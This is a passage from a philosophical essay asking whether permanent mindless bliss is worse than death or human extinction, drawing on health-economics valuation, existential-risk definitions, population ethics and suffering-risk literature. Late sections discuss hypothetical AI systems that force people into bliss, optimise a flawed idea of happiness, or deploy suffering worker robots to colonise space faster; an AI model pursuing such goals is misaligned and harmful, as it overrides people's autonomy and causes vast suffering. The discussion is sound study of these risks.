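People who call permanent unconsciousness worse than death may be thinking of their family's grief and the cost of care, or may feel disgust at the thought of their own body lying there for years. Some may suspect that the patient is secretly aware and trapped. Others may not mean the phrase literally. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* warns against assuming that people who call a condition worse than death want doctors to let patients in that condition die. Relatives sometimes find it hard to describe the patient as either alive or dead. In *The living dead?*, which compares attitudes in Germany and the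 United States, one patient's brother says "He's already dead", then says the only reason he isn't dead is that his heart still pumps.

If a survey found that most people rate mindless bliss as worse than death, we would need to know how the same people rate a coma to understand why. Suppose they rated both as worse than death, but bliss as better than the coma. They would be giving the pleasure some weight, and would probably dislike something the two states share, such as a body that lives on without the person's mind. If they rated bliss as worse than the coma, they would have to think that the pleasure makes the condition worse, which would support the idea that mindless pleasure is degrading.

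That second result is possible, because people in one study rated a chronic minimally conscious state as worse than the vegetative state. But someone who is minimally conscious may be able to suffer, which the woman in the chair can't do.

### Measuring values below zero

Health economists put numbers on such judgments to compare the benefits of different treatments. On their scale, a year in full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. In the time trade-off method, people say how many healthy years they would accept in place of ten years in some condition. Someone who would accept four healthy years gives the condition a value of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

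This doesn't work for a condition that someone considers worse than death, because the person would rather have no more years at all than ten years in it. The lead-time version solves the problem by adding ten healthy years that the person can give up. Life A consists of *x* healthy years followed by death. Life B consists of ten healthy years, then ten years in the condition, then death. The researcher changes *x* until the person finds the two lives equally good. If a year in the condition is worth *v*, life A is worth *x* and life B is worth 10 + 10*v*, so

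*v* = (*x* − 10) ÷ 10

A person who is indifferent at *x* = 12 values the condition at 0.2, which is better than death. A person who is indifferent at *x* = 6 would give up four healthy years to avoid ten years in the condition, which gives a value of −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, for a person who would give up all ten healthy years. Someone who thinks the condition is even worse has no more healthy years to give up, so the method can't measure how much worse.

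Suppose the woman would accept six healthy years instead of ten healthy years followed by ten of bliss. The formula scores each year of bliss at −0.4, as if it contained more bad than good. But she might be giving up four healthy years to avoid ending her life as a mindless body, and she might give up the same four however long the bliss lasted.

We could find out by asking her about forty years of bliss instead of ten. If each year is worth −0.4, forty years are worth −16, and she should prefer to give up all ten healthy years and die immediately. If she objects only to ending up that way, she should still accept six healthy years, and the formula, now (*x* − 10) ÷ 40, would give −0.1 a year. Velleman's idea that a bad last chapter can spoil a life suggests her answer would be closer to the second.

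Even a well-measured number shows only what the woman prefers, and she might give up the four years for her children's sake rather than her own.

These values also depend on circumstances outside the condition, so the same level of pain or disability can be judged better than death in one situation and worse in another. *Does context matter?* used a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, each with five levels, giving 3,125 possible states. With no further information, people's choices implied that 15.5 per cent of these states were worse than being dead in Australia, 12.2 per cent in the United Kingdom and 5.3 per cent in Ireland. When the researchers added that the person had three months to live and limited support, the figures rose to 32.5, 24.6 and 14.7 per cent.

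The questionnaire would be a poor measure of mindless bliss because it has no question about how good a person feels once nothing is wrong. For both mindless bliss and mindless contentment, it would record that the woman can't walk, wash or carry on her usual activities, and that she has no pain or anxiety.

People seem to fear the loss of their minds more than any state in the questionnaire. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* tested a simpler version for young people. When people judged its worst state, 23.1 per cent of those judging it for an adult and 32.8 per cent of those judging it for a child considered it better than death. The researchers then asked whether people could think of any condition so bad that they would choose immediate death. More than half of those asked could, and most of them described a vegetative state or severe brain damage.

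### Judging a life from the outside

Hardly any of these people had lived in the conditions they were judging, and people are often bad at predicting how they would feel. CHIBE gives two reasons. The first is that people concentrate on what would change and forget what would stay the same, which psychologists call a focusing effect. Someone who imagines using a wheelchair may think only about not walking, even though they would still spend most of the day on things like reading, talking and eating. The second is that people underestimate how well they would adapt.

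Advisory Board mentions a 2004 study in which most healthy people said they would not want doctors to prolong a life of low quality. Dying people who had a low quality of life almost unanimously said they would use any treatment available, even to gain a few days. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and some of the dying people may have been afraid of death rather than pleased with their lives. But the gap is large enough to make us cautious when healthy people say they would rather be dead than live such a life.

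Part of this evidence also applies to bliss. People who refuse the surgeon's device may be concentrating on the friends and books they would lose and giving little thought to forty years of feeling wonderful.

But patients adapt to an illness by finding new things to do and new ways to see their friends, which the woman in the chair could not do. Their testimony also carries weight because they remember their earlier lives and know what it would mean to die, so when they say that life on a breathing machine is worth living, they have compared it with the alternatives. The woman can't make any such comparison. And the errors people make in imagining a condition are mostly about how it would feel, so they matter less to someone whose objection to bliss isn't about how it feels.

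People could also overrate mindless bliss. Anyone who imagines being in the chair will probably imagine noticing how good it feels, being relieved that the surgeon kept the promise, and looking forward to tomorrow. The woman would do none of these things, so some people who find the device attractive are probably picturing state (a), in which she keeps her mind.

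## A blissful future compared with extinction

Suppose machines connect everyone alive to the surgeon's device tomorrow. They look after these people for the rest of their lives, create new people to take their places, and carry on for a million years. The alternative is that everyone dies painlessly tonight and nobody ever lives again. This resembles the woman's choice, except that nobody stays outside the chair to write books or cure diseases, and most people in the blissful future will never have lived any other way.

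### Lost potential

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Humanity could lose its potential without dying out through what he calls "flawed realization", in which it develops nearly all the technology it could ever have but uses it so badly that the result is worth only a small fraction of what it might have been. In one of his examples, there are vast numbers of very happy minds, but some other crucial ingredient of a good future is missing. In another, machines build a rich and capable civilisation but have no conscious experience.

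The unconscious civilisation is state (e) on an enormous scale, and seems to be worth about as much as an empty universe. The happy minds could be in mindless bliss, or could be thoughtful, cheerful people who lack something else, such as freedom. Bostrom calls both futures existential catastrophes because they fall so far short of what humanity could have achieved, but a future can fall that far short and still be much better than extinction.

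In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks what must be lost for something to count as one. Extinction alone is too narrow a definition because it leaves out cases such as a permanent world dictatorship. Defining the catastrophe as a loss of potential also fails if potential means the value of the best future still possible. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but that rebels have a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. The best future is still possible, so on this definition no potential has been lost. The same would be true of a blissful civilisation with a 1 per cent chance that someone would wake up and switch off the devices.

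Greaves prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

value expected before − value expected after > α × (value expected before − value if humanity dies out now)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 before the devices arrive and extinction is worth 0.

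| Value of the blissful future | Share of value lost | Existential catastrophe, if α is 90%? | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | no | better |
| 5 | 95% | yes | better |
| 0 | 100% | yes | equal |
| −50 | 150% | yes | worse |

Someone who thinks pleasure is one good among many might put permanent bliss in the second row. They could call it an existential catastrophe, work hard to prevent it, and still choose it over extinction.

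Whether bliss counts as a catastrophe also depends on what we expected beforehand. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects the future to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one if we do survive. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100, this makes our current prospects worth about 0.8 × 10 = 8. If permanent bliss were worth 20, it would more than double them. Greaves discusses a name that Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for such a large improvement, an "existential eucatastrophe". But the same future would also lose four-fifths of what humanity could have achieved, which Bostrom could reasonably call a drastic loss of potential.

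### When one ingredient is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* is the best-known defence of giving a universe full of pleasure a score as low as 5 out of 100. He argues that a future without a detailed inheritance from human values would contain "almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not the real thing, and so become its own experience machine. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would ruin the future by itself, but not that every one would. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness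 would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

A blissful future with very little value would still be better than extinction, which has none. Yudkowsky calls these futures dull and pointless, and says you wouldn't mourn their loss. That description fits a future worth about zero, because losing a future worse than extinction would be a relief.

A simple calculation shows how losing one ingredient could have such a large effect. Suppose a future has three ingredients, pleasure, knowledge and freedom, each scored from 0 to 1. A future with full pleasure and nothing else scores 1 out of 3 if we add the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as a product of many factors. Even a future that scored 0.8 on each of ten factors would then be worth only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of the best. But multiplying scores between 0 and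 1 can never give a negative number, so bliss could be worse than extinction only if at least one factor were bad in itself, and critics of wireheading have trouble finding such a factor.

In the example of the replayed experience, the value of the replays depends on how we count repetition. If the mind enjoys each replay as much as the first, a hedonist will say that a million replays are a million times as good as one. Someone who thinks that an exact repeat adds nothing will say that the million are worth no more than one. That would explain why this future is worth so little, but it would still be better than extinction because it contains one excellent experience.

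Yudkowsky admits that our dislike of repetition is an accident of evolution. Most minds that pursued a goal efficiently would explore for a while and then stick to the best option they had found. He values novelty anyway, and argues that any standard we could use to judge a future has to come from us. This is a good reply to someone who says that an alien mind's love of repetition makes repetition valuable. But it gives a human hedonist no reason to care about novelty, because the hedonist's standard also comes from human experience.

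In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Hanson (2025) disputes a related argument from a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Hanson summarises it, happy states of mind are rare, so the AI systems that replace us are unlikely to have any. Hanson replies that joy is probably common. He also thinks the book's arguments are too broad, because they would apply to any descendants who differed from us today, including biological ones. If Hanson is right, a future that loses most of our values may still contain a great deal of joy, but he doesn't discuss how much joy is worth by itself.

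Bostrom returned to that question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what would make life worth living once machines could do everything better than we can. He begins with pleasure, which he takes very seriously, and adds four other things: experiences with a rich texture, such as the appreciation of beauty; activities done for their own sake; artificial purposes, like those people adopt when they play a game; and ties to other people and to traditions. Mindless bliss provides pleasure but almost none of the other four. Because Bostrom is describing how good a utopia could be, his list is a reason to want more than pleasure, but it gives no reason to prefer extinction to mindless bliss.

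MacAskill imagines a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, this future might lack almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, as hedonists believe, a civilisation of scholars, artists and friends could be a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have supported far more happiness. At present, the main theories of well-being have similar practical implications, since money, health and education tend to benefit people on all of them. Their implications would differ much more once a civilisation could design minds from scratch, and choosing the wrong theory could then be disastrous.

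### Putting a number on it

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare how good different futures are. Suppose we could choose between a guarantee of permanent bliss and a gamble that leads to a near-best future with probability *p* and to immediate extinction otherwise. If the two options are equally good when *p* is 5 per cent, bliss is worth 5 per cent as much as the near-best future.

Like the basic time trade-off method, this gamble can't give a score below zero. We can instead compare certain extinction with a gamble between the near-best future, with probability *q*, and permanent bliss. If these are equally good, and the near-best future is worth 1, then

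*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × *v* = 0

where *v* is the value of bliss. So *v* = −*q* ÷ (1 − *q*). If it takes a 20 per cent chance of the near-best future to make up for an 80 per cent chance of bliss, bliss is worth −0.25.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that thinking a gamble has the better prospects doesn't commit anyone to taking it, because we might think it wrong to risk everyone's lives without asking them. A future can also score low without being unpleasant or trivial. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, and argue that even this might fall far short of the best feasible future. A critic who puts bliss at 5 per cent could therefore still think it much better than the world today.

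### Between worthless and wonderful

Permanent bliss is an awkward case for Bostrom's Maxipok rule if it is far in value from both the best future and a worthless one. Under the rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that this would be good advice if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or close to one very high value, but they don't think futures are divided that way.

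One of their reasons is moral uncertainty. Suppose someone is 30 per cent confident in hedonism, on which permanent bliss scores 100, and 70 per cent confident in a theory on which it scores 5. The expected score of permanent bliss is then 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 = 33.5. This assumes that we can compare scores across theories, which some philosophers doubt. Another reason is that different groups might divide the resources of space. If half went to happiness machines and half to people living full lives, the result would again score somewhere in the middle on most theories.

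Following maxipok could also lower the expected value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable forever. If the future is otherwise worth 100, forming the government gives an expected value of 95 and refusing gives 99. A follower of maxipok would still form the government because it lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. A permanent implant that kept everyone too contented to attack anyone could lower expected value in the same way.

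Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve until they were close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds with the example of an immortal dictator who might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Mindlessly blissful people would be even less likely to improve their civilisation, because a dictator can reconsider. Unless the machines looking after them intervened, nobody could notice that anything was missing. Even someone who thinks permanent bliss might be the best future therefore has a strong reason to avoid it, since people who can still think could choose it later.

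Extinction is at least as hard to undo, so this doesn't help the case for preferring it.

### Wireheading as a cause of decline

Widespread wireheading might also lead a civilisation towards extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a world without machines that can reliably feed everyone, in which people who can stimulate their own brains stop working, having children and looking after their health. They think this is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. But low birth rates, overdoses and self-neglect could contribute to a collapse of civilisation, and extinction might eventually follow.

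They acknowledge that no addiction has yet caused a global catastrophe. Addictions usually either spread slowly enough for societies to respond or affect too few people to threaten society as a whole. In the United States, opioid overdoses killed about 49,000 people in 2017, under 2 per cent of the country's roughly 2.7 million annual deaths. That is a terrible toll, but it did not come close to ending American civilisation.

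Turchin and Denkenberger worry that future ways of producing pleasure could be cheap, powerful and almost impossible to ban. Implanting electrodes in the brain costs 30,000 to 50,000 dollars, but in 2015 researchers created a yeast that produces the opioid hydrocodone, and people might one day grow much more addictive drugs at home. In a novel by the Strugatsky brothers, anyone can build a device from an ordinary radio that produces hallucinations so pleasant that users die of exhaustion. Once people know how to make something like this, the police can't stop it by seizing shipments. Turchin and Denkenberger add that mass unemployment and a basic income would give people more time and money to pursue such pleasures.

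The argument is reasonable as a warning about addiction, but it holds only if nearly everyone gives in. People who resisted would keep having children and raising them to be wary of the device, so a population might shrink for several generations and then recover. The decline would also probably not be blissful, because most of the addictions that Turchin and Denkenberger describe involve considerable craving and illness, which makes them closer to state (d) than to (b).

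If the pleasure were real, a hedonist would still consider a decline of this kind better than immediate extinction, because people would have some happy decades first. But it could be one of the worst outcomes in the long run, because humanity would lose everything that might have come afterwards.

### How many minds, and which ones count

The woman's choice involved one life, but a blissful civilisation could create trillions of new ones. Philosophers disagree about how much these lives would add to the value of the future.

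On the total view, *N* minds that each have a lifetime well-being of *w* add *Nw* to the value of the future. A trillion blissful minds at 2 add 2 trillion, while ten billion excellent ordinary lives at 100 add 1 trillion. So if blissful minds take few enough resources to be created in huge numbers, permanent bliss can be better on the total view than an ordinary utopia, as well as better than extinction. Many philosophers find it repugnant that enough slightly good lives could be better than any number of excellent ones.

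Critical-level views avoid this by counting a new life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some positive level *c*. The minds then add *N*(*w* − *c*). Suppose there are 10 billion minds at a level of 2, and *c* is 3:

10 billion × (2 − 3) = −10 billion

This future is worse than an empty one, although every life in it is worth living for the person who lives it. It also ranks equal to a future in which a billion people have miserable lives, each at −7, because 1 billion × (−7 − 3) is also −10 billion. That is hard to accept, at least for anyone who thinks it matters whether people are glad to be alive.

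The length of each life also matters on a critical-level view. Suppose bliss is worth 6 a year and *c* is 100. One person who enjoys forty years of it has a lifetime total of 240 and adds 240 − 100 = 140. Four people who enjoy ten years each have lifetime totals of 60 and together add 4 × (60 − 100) = −160. On the total view, the two cases are equally good because they contain the same amount of pleasure. MacAskill notes that on a critical-level view, a future of happy but very short-lived beings, such as digital minds that are shut down after one task, might have negative value. He suggests that such a view can be understood as the total view combined with the idea that each death is bad in itself.

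People who are already alive exist in both futures, so the critical level doesn't affect how we compare the futures for them. If the device gives each of 8 billion people an extra 240, it adds 1,920 billion compared with killing them tonight. Each new ten-year life then subtracts 40, so 48 billion such lives would cancel the gain. A critical-level theorist might therefore want to give bliss to everyone alive and create nobody afterwards. Ordinary lives with the same low totals would subtract just as much, so the theory doesn't show that there is anything bad about bliss.

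Variable-value views combine total and average well-being. On these views, even blissful minds could make a future worse if they lowered the average enough.

On person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If never existing can't be worse for anyone, a million years of blissful descendants give us no reason to prefer bliss to extinction. Many people who hold such views still count miserable lives against a future, but the blissful descendants aren't miserable. The comparison then depends on the 8 billion people alive tonight, each of whom is in the woman's position. On the earlier figures for weak ties to the future, the device is worth 12 more than death to someone who doesn't mind it, and 8 less to someone with a serious objection to ending their life that way. If we can add up gains and losses across people, extinction is better only when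 more than 60 per cent of them have such an objection.

The answer is different if, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz hold, existing can be better for a person than never existing. Each blissful descendant would then benefit from being created, and their happiness could count in favour of the future.

Person-affecting views also make it harder to define an existential catastrophe. Greaves uses extinction as the standard for what counts as extremely bad, but notes that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view. If extinction is not so bad, a future can be "as bad as extinction" without being a catastrophe. Greaves leaves open what the standard should be in that case.

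### Worse than paperclips

Yudkowsky calls the risk of a fate worse than death on this scale a hyperexistential risk. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines it as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The paperclips stand for anything worthless that a badly designed AI might make.

This threshold is slightly different from extinction. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might one day evolve or arrive and make good use of our part of the universe. A blissful civilisation that spread through the galaxy could prevent that, which might be a reason to prefer extinction. But paperclips filling the same space would prevent it too, so this reason can't make bliss worse than paperclips.

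Whether permanent bliss is worse than paperclips depends on what we value.

| What matters | Bliss compared with paperclips |
|---|---|
| Total pleasure minus suffering | much better |
| Several goods, one of which is pleasure | better, perhaps only slightly |
| Pleasure, but only when combined with other goods | equal |
| Only the avoidance of suffering | equal |
| Several goods and bads, with mindlessness a bad that outweighs pleasure | worse |
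| Well-being above a critical level | worse, if there are enough new lives below that level |
| Only effects on people alive now | depends on what is good for them |

Most of these answers don't imply that a blissful future is worse than extinction. Those that do must assume that it contains something very bad beyond the loss of good things, count lives in a controversial way, or rely on the objections of people alive today. Yudkowsky seems to consider such futures close to extinction in value, since *Value is Fragile* likens a future that has lost our values to a universe covered in paperclips.

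The answer also matters for Arbital's advice to AI designers. Arbital's typical example of a hyperexistential catastrophe is Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer torments the last few humans. Most goals an AI might have would merely kill us, so an AI would have to aim at something we especially hate to cause such an outcome. Arbital therefore advises against giving early AI systems a full description of human values, because an error could reverse it and make the AI pursue what we want least. But an AI could produce permanent bliss without knowing our worst fears, just by following a crude instruction to make people happy. If bliss were worse than extinction, hyperexistential catastrophes would be easier to cause by accident than Arbital assumes, and they could happen even if we hid our worst fears from the AI.

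## Why a blissful future is usually not called a suffering risk

Someone who thinks permanent mindless bliss is worse than extinction would consider it a hyperexistential catastrophe, but usually not a suffering risk, or s-risk. An s-risk has to involve suffering, and people in mindless bliss don't suffer. Writers have changed other parts of the definition over the years but have kept this requirement.

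### What counts as a suffering risk

Much of the early work on suffering risks came from the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Sotala and Gloor, who worked there, define a suffering risk as one whose bad outcome would cause "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Max Daniel gave almost the same definition in a talk, published as the institute's *S-risks* (2017), but said "cosmic" instead of "astronomical". Both definitions therefore require an enormous amount of severe suffering.

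Daniel retells an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man called Matt wants Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run her owner's smart home. She refuses, so he speeds up time for her, and she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Greta suffers severely, but she is only one person, and Daniel says her story isn't an s-risk.

A galaxy full of happy people who occasionally have headaches would contain a lot of suffering, but none of it would be severe. Some versions of the definition of a suffering risk left out the word "severe", so this future could have qualified if there were enough headaches. In a comment on Michael Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), Lukas Gloor explains that this put readers off, because calling such a future a suffering risk seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent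 the whole utopia.

That was one reason for a newer definition, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* credits to a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Gloor. S-risks are now defined as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means significant compared with the future suffering that we should expect and that we or our descendants might have some control over. This definition also omits the word "severe", but the guide describes the victims of s-risks as suffering intensely.

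Mindless bliss doesn't qualify as a suffering risk under any of these definitions. Minds in state (b) don't suffer, so their total suffering is zero whether there are 10 billion of them or 10²⁵. A switch to permanent bliss would reduce expected suffering. Sotala and Gloor suggest that designing minds to run on Pearce's gradients of bliss might help to avoid suffering outcomes, although those minds would be in state (a).

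A blissful future could still be pointless, degrading and impossible to undo. Those are reasons to call it an existential catastrophe, and it fits well with a type Aird describes, which Toby Ord calls a "desired dystopia". Many of the people alive during a desired dystopia want what is happening, so perhaps nobody living through it would recognise it as a catastrophe. One of Ord's examples is a world in which we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that can't feel anything, without realising how much less valuable they are. People who chose mindless bliss would be making a similar choice, except that they would enjoy the result.

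### From individuals to civilisations

Sotala and Gloor introduce suffering risks by arguing that a civilisation can suffer a fate worse than extinction, just as a person can suffer one worse than death. They start from a chart in which Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. One person's death is "terminal" for that person, and extinction is terminal for everyone. The chart also allowed for "hellish" outcomes, which are worse than terminal ones, but Bostrom gave no examples. Sotala and Gloor add long torture followed by death for an individual, and a "global hellscape" for humanity.

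To show that individuals can have such fates, they cite torture, people choosing euthanasia where it is legal, and the survey of hospital patients in Pennsylvania. The conditions they mention from the survey (incontinence, relying on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed) involve dependence and lost abilities at least as much as pain.

If the conditions in the survey can in themselves make a life worse than death, then by Sotala and Gloor's own analogy, a civilisation of people in surgeon's chairs could be worse than extinction even if no one in it suffers. If the patients were only dreading humiliation, their answers don't apply to people who can't feel humiliated, and the survey is no reason to think that such a civilisation is worse than extinction.

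Sotala and Gloor divide suffering outcomes into three classes, using a simplified calculation that counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0.

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population may be suffering terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction suffers more than everyone in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time.
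- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

Suppose 6 billion people in one generation have unhappy lives and 4 billion have happy ones. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, the total is −2 billion, which makes this a net suffering outcome. If ten generations of 10 billion happy people follow, the total rises to 98 billion, so the outcome isn't pan-generational. It would be pan-generational if every later generation were like the first.

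Permanent bliss scores +1 for every person, so it doesn't belong to any of the three classes. This doesn't show that such a future would be good, because the calculation is crude. It gives an ecstatic life the same score as a slightly pleasant one, so 6 billion slightly unhappy people outweigh 4 billion ecstatic ones. It also ignores any other way in which a pleasant life might be bad. Sotala and Gloor recognise that a future can be flawed without much suffering. In a note, they mention a short story by Yudkowsky about a failed utopia that doesn't seem to contain enormous suffering.

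### Mild unhappiness and human pets

*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, has changed over time in how severe it says the suffering must be. Earlier versions defined s-risks by the amount of suffering alone. One gave the example of "tiling the universe with mildly unhappy experiences", which it called an s-risk but very likely not a fate worse than death. Under that version, some s-risks were therefore not hyperexistential.

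The editors may have been wrong about the example. If a person's mild unhappiness is worth −0.01 and nothing in their life is good, their life is slightly worse than no experience, and 10²⁵ such lives are worth −10²³ in total. A universe of mildly unhappy people is better than an empty one only if their lives also contain something good, such as friendship, or if being conscious is itself worth something, as Nagel thinks.

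The current entry avoids the problem by requiring "intense" suffering. Its example is a universe tiled with experiences of *severe* suffering. According to LessWrong, arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential, because such a universe would probably be worse than death. That is true of the example, but not of every s-risk. The Foundational Research Institute's page on Daniel's talk, in a passage added in 2019, describes a hypothetical universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. It would contain an astronomical amount of severe suffering, but many people would prefer it to an empty universe. In Sotala and Gloor's simplified calculation, it counts as three happy lives for every unhappy one.

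The LessWrong entry leaves open whether all hyperexistential risks are s-risks. Mindless bliss is a good test case because, if it is worse than death, it is a hyperexistential catastrophe without suffering. So we can't answer the question without deciding whether a life that feels good can fall below the neutral level.

The entry also has a table that sorts existential risks by whether they involve extinction and whether they involve suffering. The box for neither includes a badly designed AI that keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but doesn't cause immense suffering. People in permanent bliss belong in the same box, because machines look after them and keep them comfortable, but they will never achieve anything again. Their lives may be less rich than a pet's, since a pet can get to know its owner.

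### Two questions in one grid

LessWrong's table classifies futures by whether humanity survives. For placing the five states, it is more useful to ask whether a future is worse than extinction. The table below covers a hypothetical huge civilisation in which everyone is in the same state, and adds torture and a mixed world for comparison.

| | Severe suffering | No severe suffering |
|---|---|---|
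| **Worse than extinction** | Torture; (d) compulsive stimulation, if the craving is severe and brings little pleasure | (b) mindless bliss and (c) mindless contentment, if mindlessness is a positive bad that outweighs the pleasure |
| **Not worse than extinction** | A mostly happy world with a suffering minority, on views that let happiness outweigh suffering | (a) strong pleasure with the mind intact; (b) and (c) on most other views; (e) no experience, which is equal to extinction |

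Suffering risks are in the left-hand column and hyperexistential risks are in the top row, if we ignore the small difference between extinction and paperclips. Torture belongs to both categories, which is probably why people often treat them as the same thing.

The arguments about positive bads, life stories and lost autonomy can only move mindless bliss up or down the right-hand column. If Velleman's ideas about how a bad ending can spoil a life story convinced everyone that bliss is worse than death, it would go in the top right-hand box, for futures that are worse than death but contain no suffering. It still wouldn't be a suffering risk, because a life story can end badly without anyone suffering. A blissful future belongs in the left-hand column only if someone in it suffers.

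### Craving that looks like bliss

A blissful future would most directly become a suffering risk if the bliss were fake. If the device produced "wanting" without "liking", the civilisation would be in state (d) rather than (b). Even people who reject tranquilism would probably agree that decades of frantic, unsatisfied craving are severe suffering.

It might be impossible to tell from outside whether people in a supposedly blissful future were suffering. Daniel worries that the first artificial minds able to suffer may be "voiceless", or unable to tell us in writing how they feel, and that we might therefore hurt huge numbers of them without noticing. Mindlessly blissful humans would be voiceless too. If their pleasure faded after ten years and only the craving remained, none of them could complain, and a machine that counted smiles or lever presses might not detect the problem.

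A fault in the shared design could affect everyone, not only the people whose individual devices are faulty. If the design had a 1 per cent chance of producing craving in everybody who used it, the expected number of sufferers in a population of 10²⁵ would be 10²³. A wireheading epidemic on Earth like the one Turchin and Denkenberger fear might ruin billions of lives, but it would count as astronomical only if it spread to other planets or lasted for a very long time.

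The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes a similar mistake, in which an AI that cares about minds but has a flawed idea of happiness might deliberately create as many suffering minds as it can, believing that they are happy. The guide calls near misses like this a particular danger. An AI that is trying to make people happy has much more reason to fill the universe with feelings than one that doesn't care how anyone feels, so a small error about which feelings are good could be disastrous. An AI that judged happiness by how hard people worked for more stimulation would make this error.

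### Forcing people into bliss

Many people would be terrified if machines came to connect them to the device against their will, and their fear would be suffering even if the bliss that followed was not. Whether this fear is a suffering risk depends on how many people experience it.

If all 8 billion people on Earth spent a week in terror before the machines reached them, they would endure about 150 million person-years of fear in total. If 2 per cent of people are suffering severely at any given time, an ordinary year already contains about 160 million person-years of severe suffering. Forced conversion would be a horrifying crime, but it would cause roughly as much severe suffering as one more year of normal life, and then human suffering would stop. The total could become astronomical if the civilisation kept creating ordinary minds and then converting them. One week of terror for each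 of 10²⁵ minds comes to about 2 × 10²³ person-years.

Forcing people into bliss doesn't by itself make the outcome an s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide concentrates on involuntary suffering, though a footnote explains that the definition doesn't require the suffering to be involuntary. Either way, there must be suffering, so being forced to feel wonderful doesn't count. The machines would commit a very serious wrong by violating everyone's right to run their own lives, but they could do so without causing anyone pain.

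### Who runs the machines?

Somebody or something has to feed the people in the chairs and repair the devices. If the workers are simple machines that can't feel anything, they add no suffering. But Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it is an effective way to guide behaviour, and perhaps the simplest one. A superintelligent AI that needed workers might therefore build some that could suffer. Sotala and Gloor also mention a theory that negative emotions push us towards specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage us to play, explore and build up skills and friendships. An AI that only wanted its workers to do their jobs might see little reason to give them positive emotions as well.

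Suppose there is one suffering worker for every million people in bliss. In a population of 10 billion, that makes 10,000 workers, which is terrible but not astronomical. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. That population would include 10¹⁹ suffering workers, about a hundred million times the number of humans who have ever lived. Whether they would suffer more than all the animals in Earth's history depends partly on whether insects can suffer. If a civilisation had a million such stars, there would be less doubt that its workers would suffer more than those animals.

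This is an astronomical suffering outcome, even though 99.9999 per cent of minds feel wonderful. It isn't a net suffering outcome, because happy minds vastly outnumber unhappy ones. For the total to fall below zero, a worker's life would have to be a million times as bad as a blissful life is good.

People who want as much happiness as possible might build such a world knowingly. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligent AI with classical utilitarian goals that prefers robots that don't suffer, but also wants to fill the universe with happy lives quickly. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, spending a year on designing painless robots would lose about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives, so the AI might use robots that suffer instead.

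Whether this would be acceptable depends on how we weigh suffering against happiness. According to Sotala and Gloor, classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if it were unavoidable in creating even more happiness, but would always want to avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome. Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Sotala and Gloor cite Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Some of its citizens leave when they find out. A commenter on *Mini map of s-risks*, a post that lists possible causes of extreme suffering, quotes an example with an even smaller proportion of victims, a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one in 10 billion is unhappy, which is about one child on present-day Earth, but the Foundational Research Institute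 still called this an s-risk.

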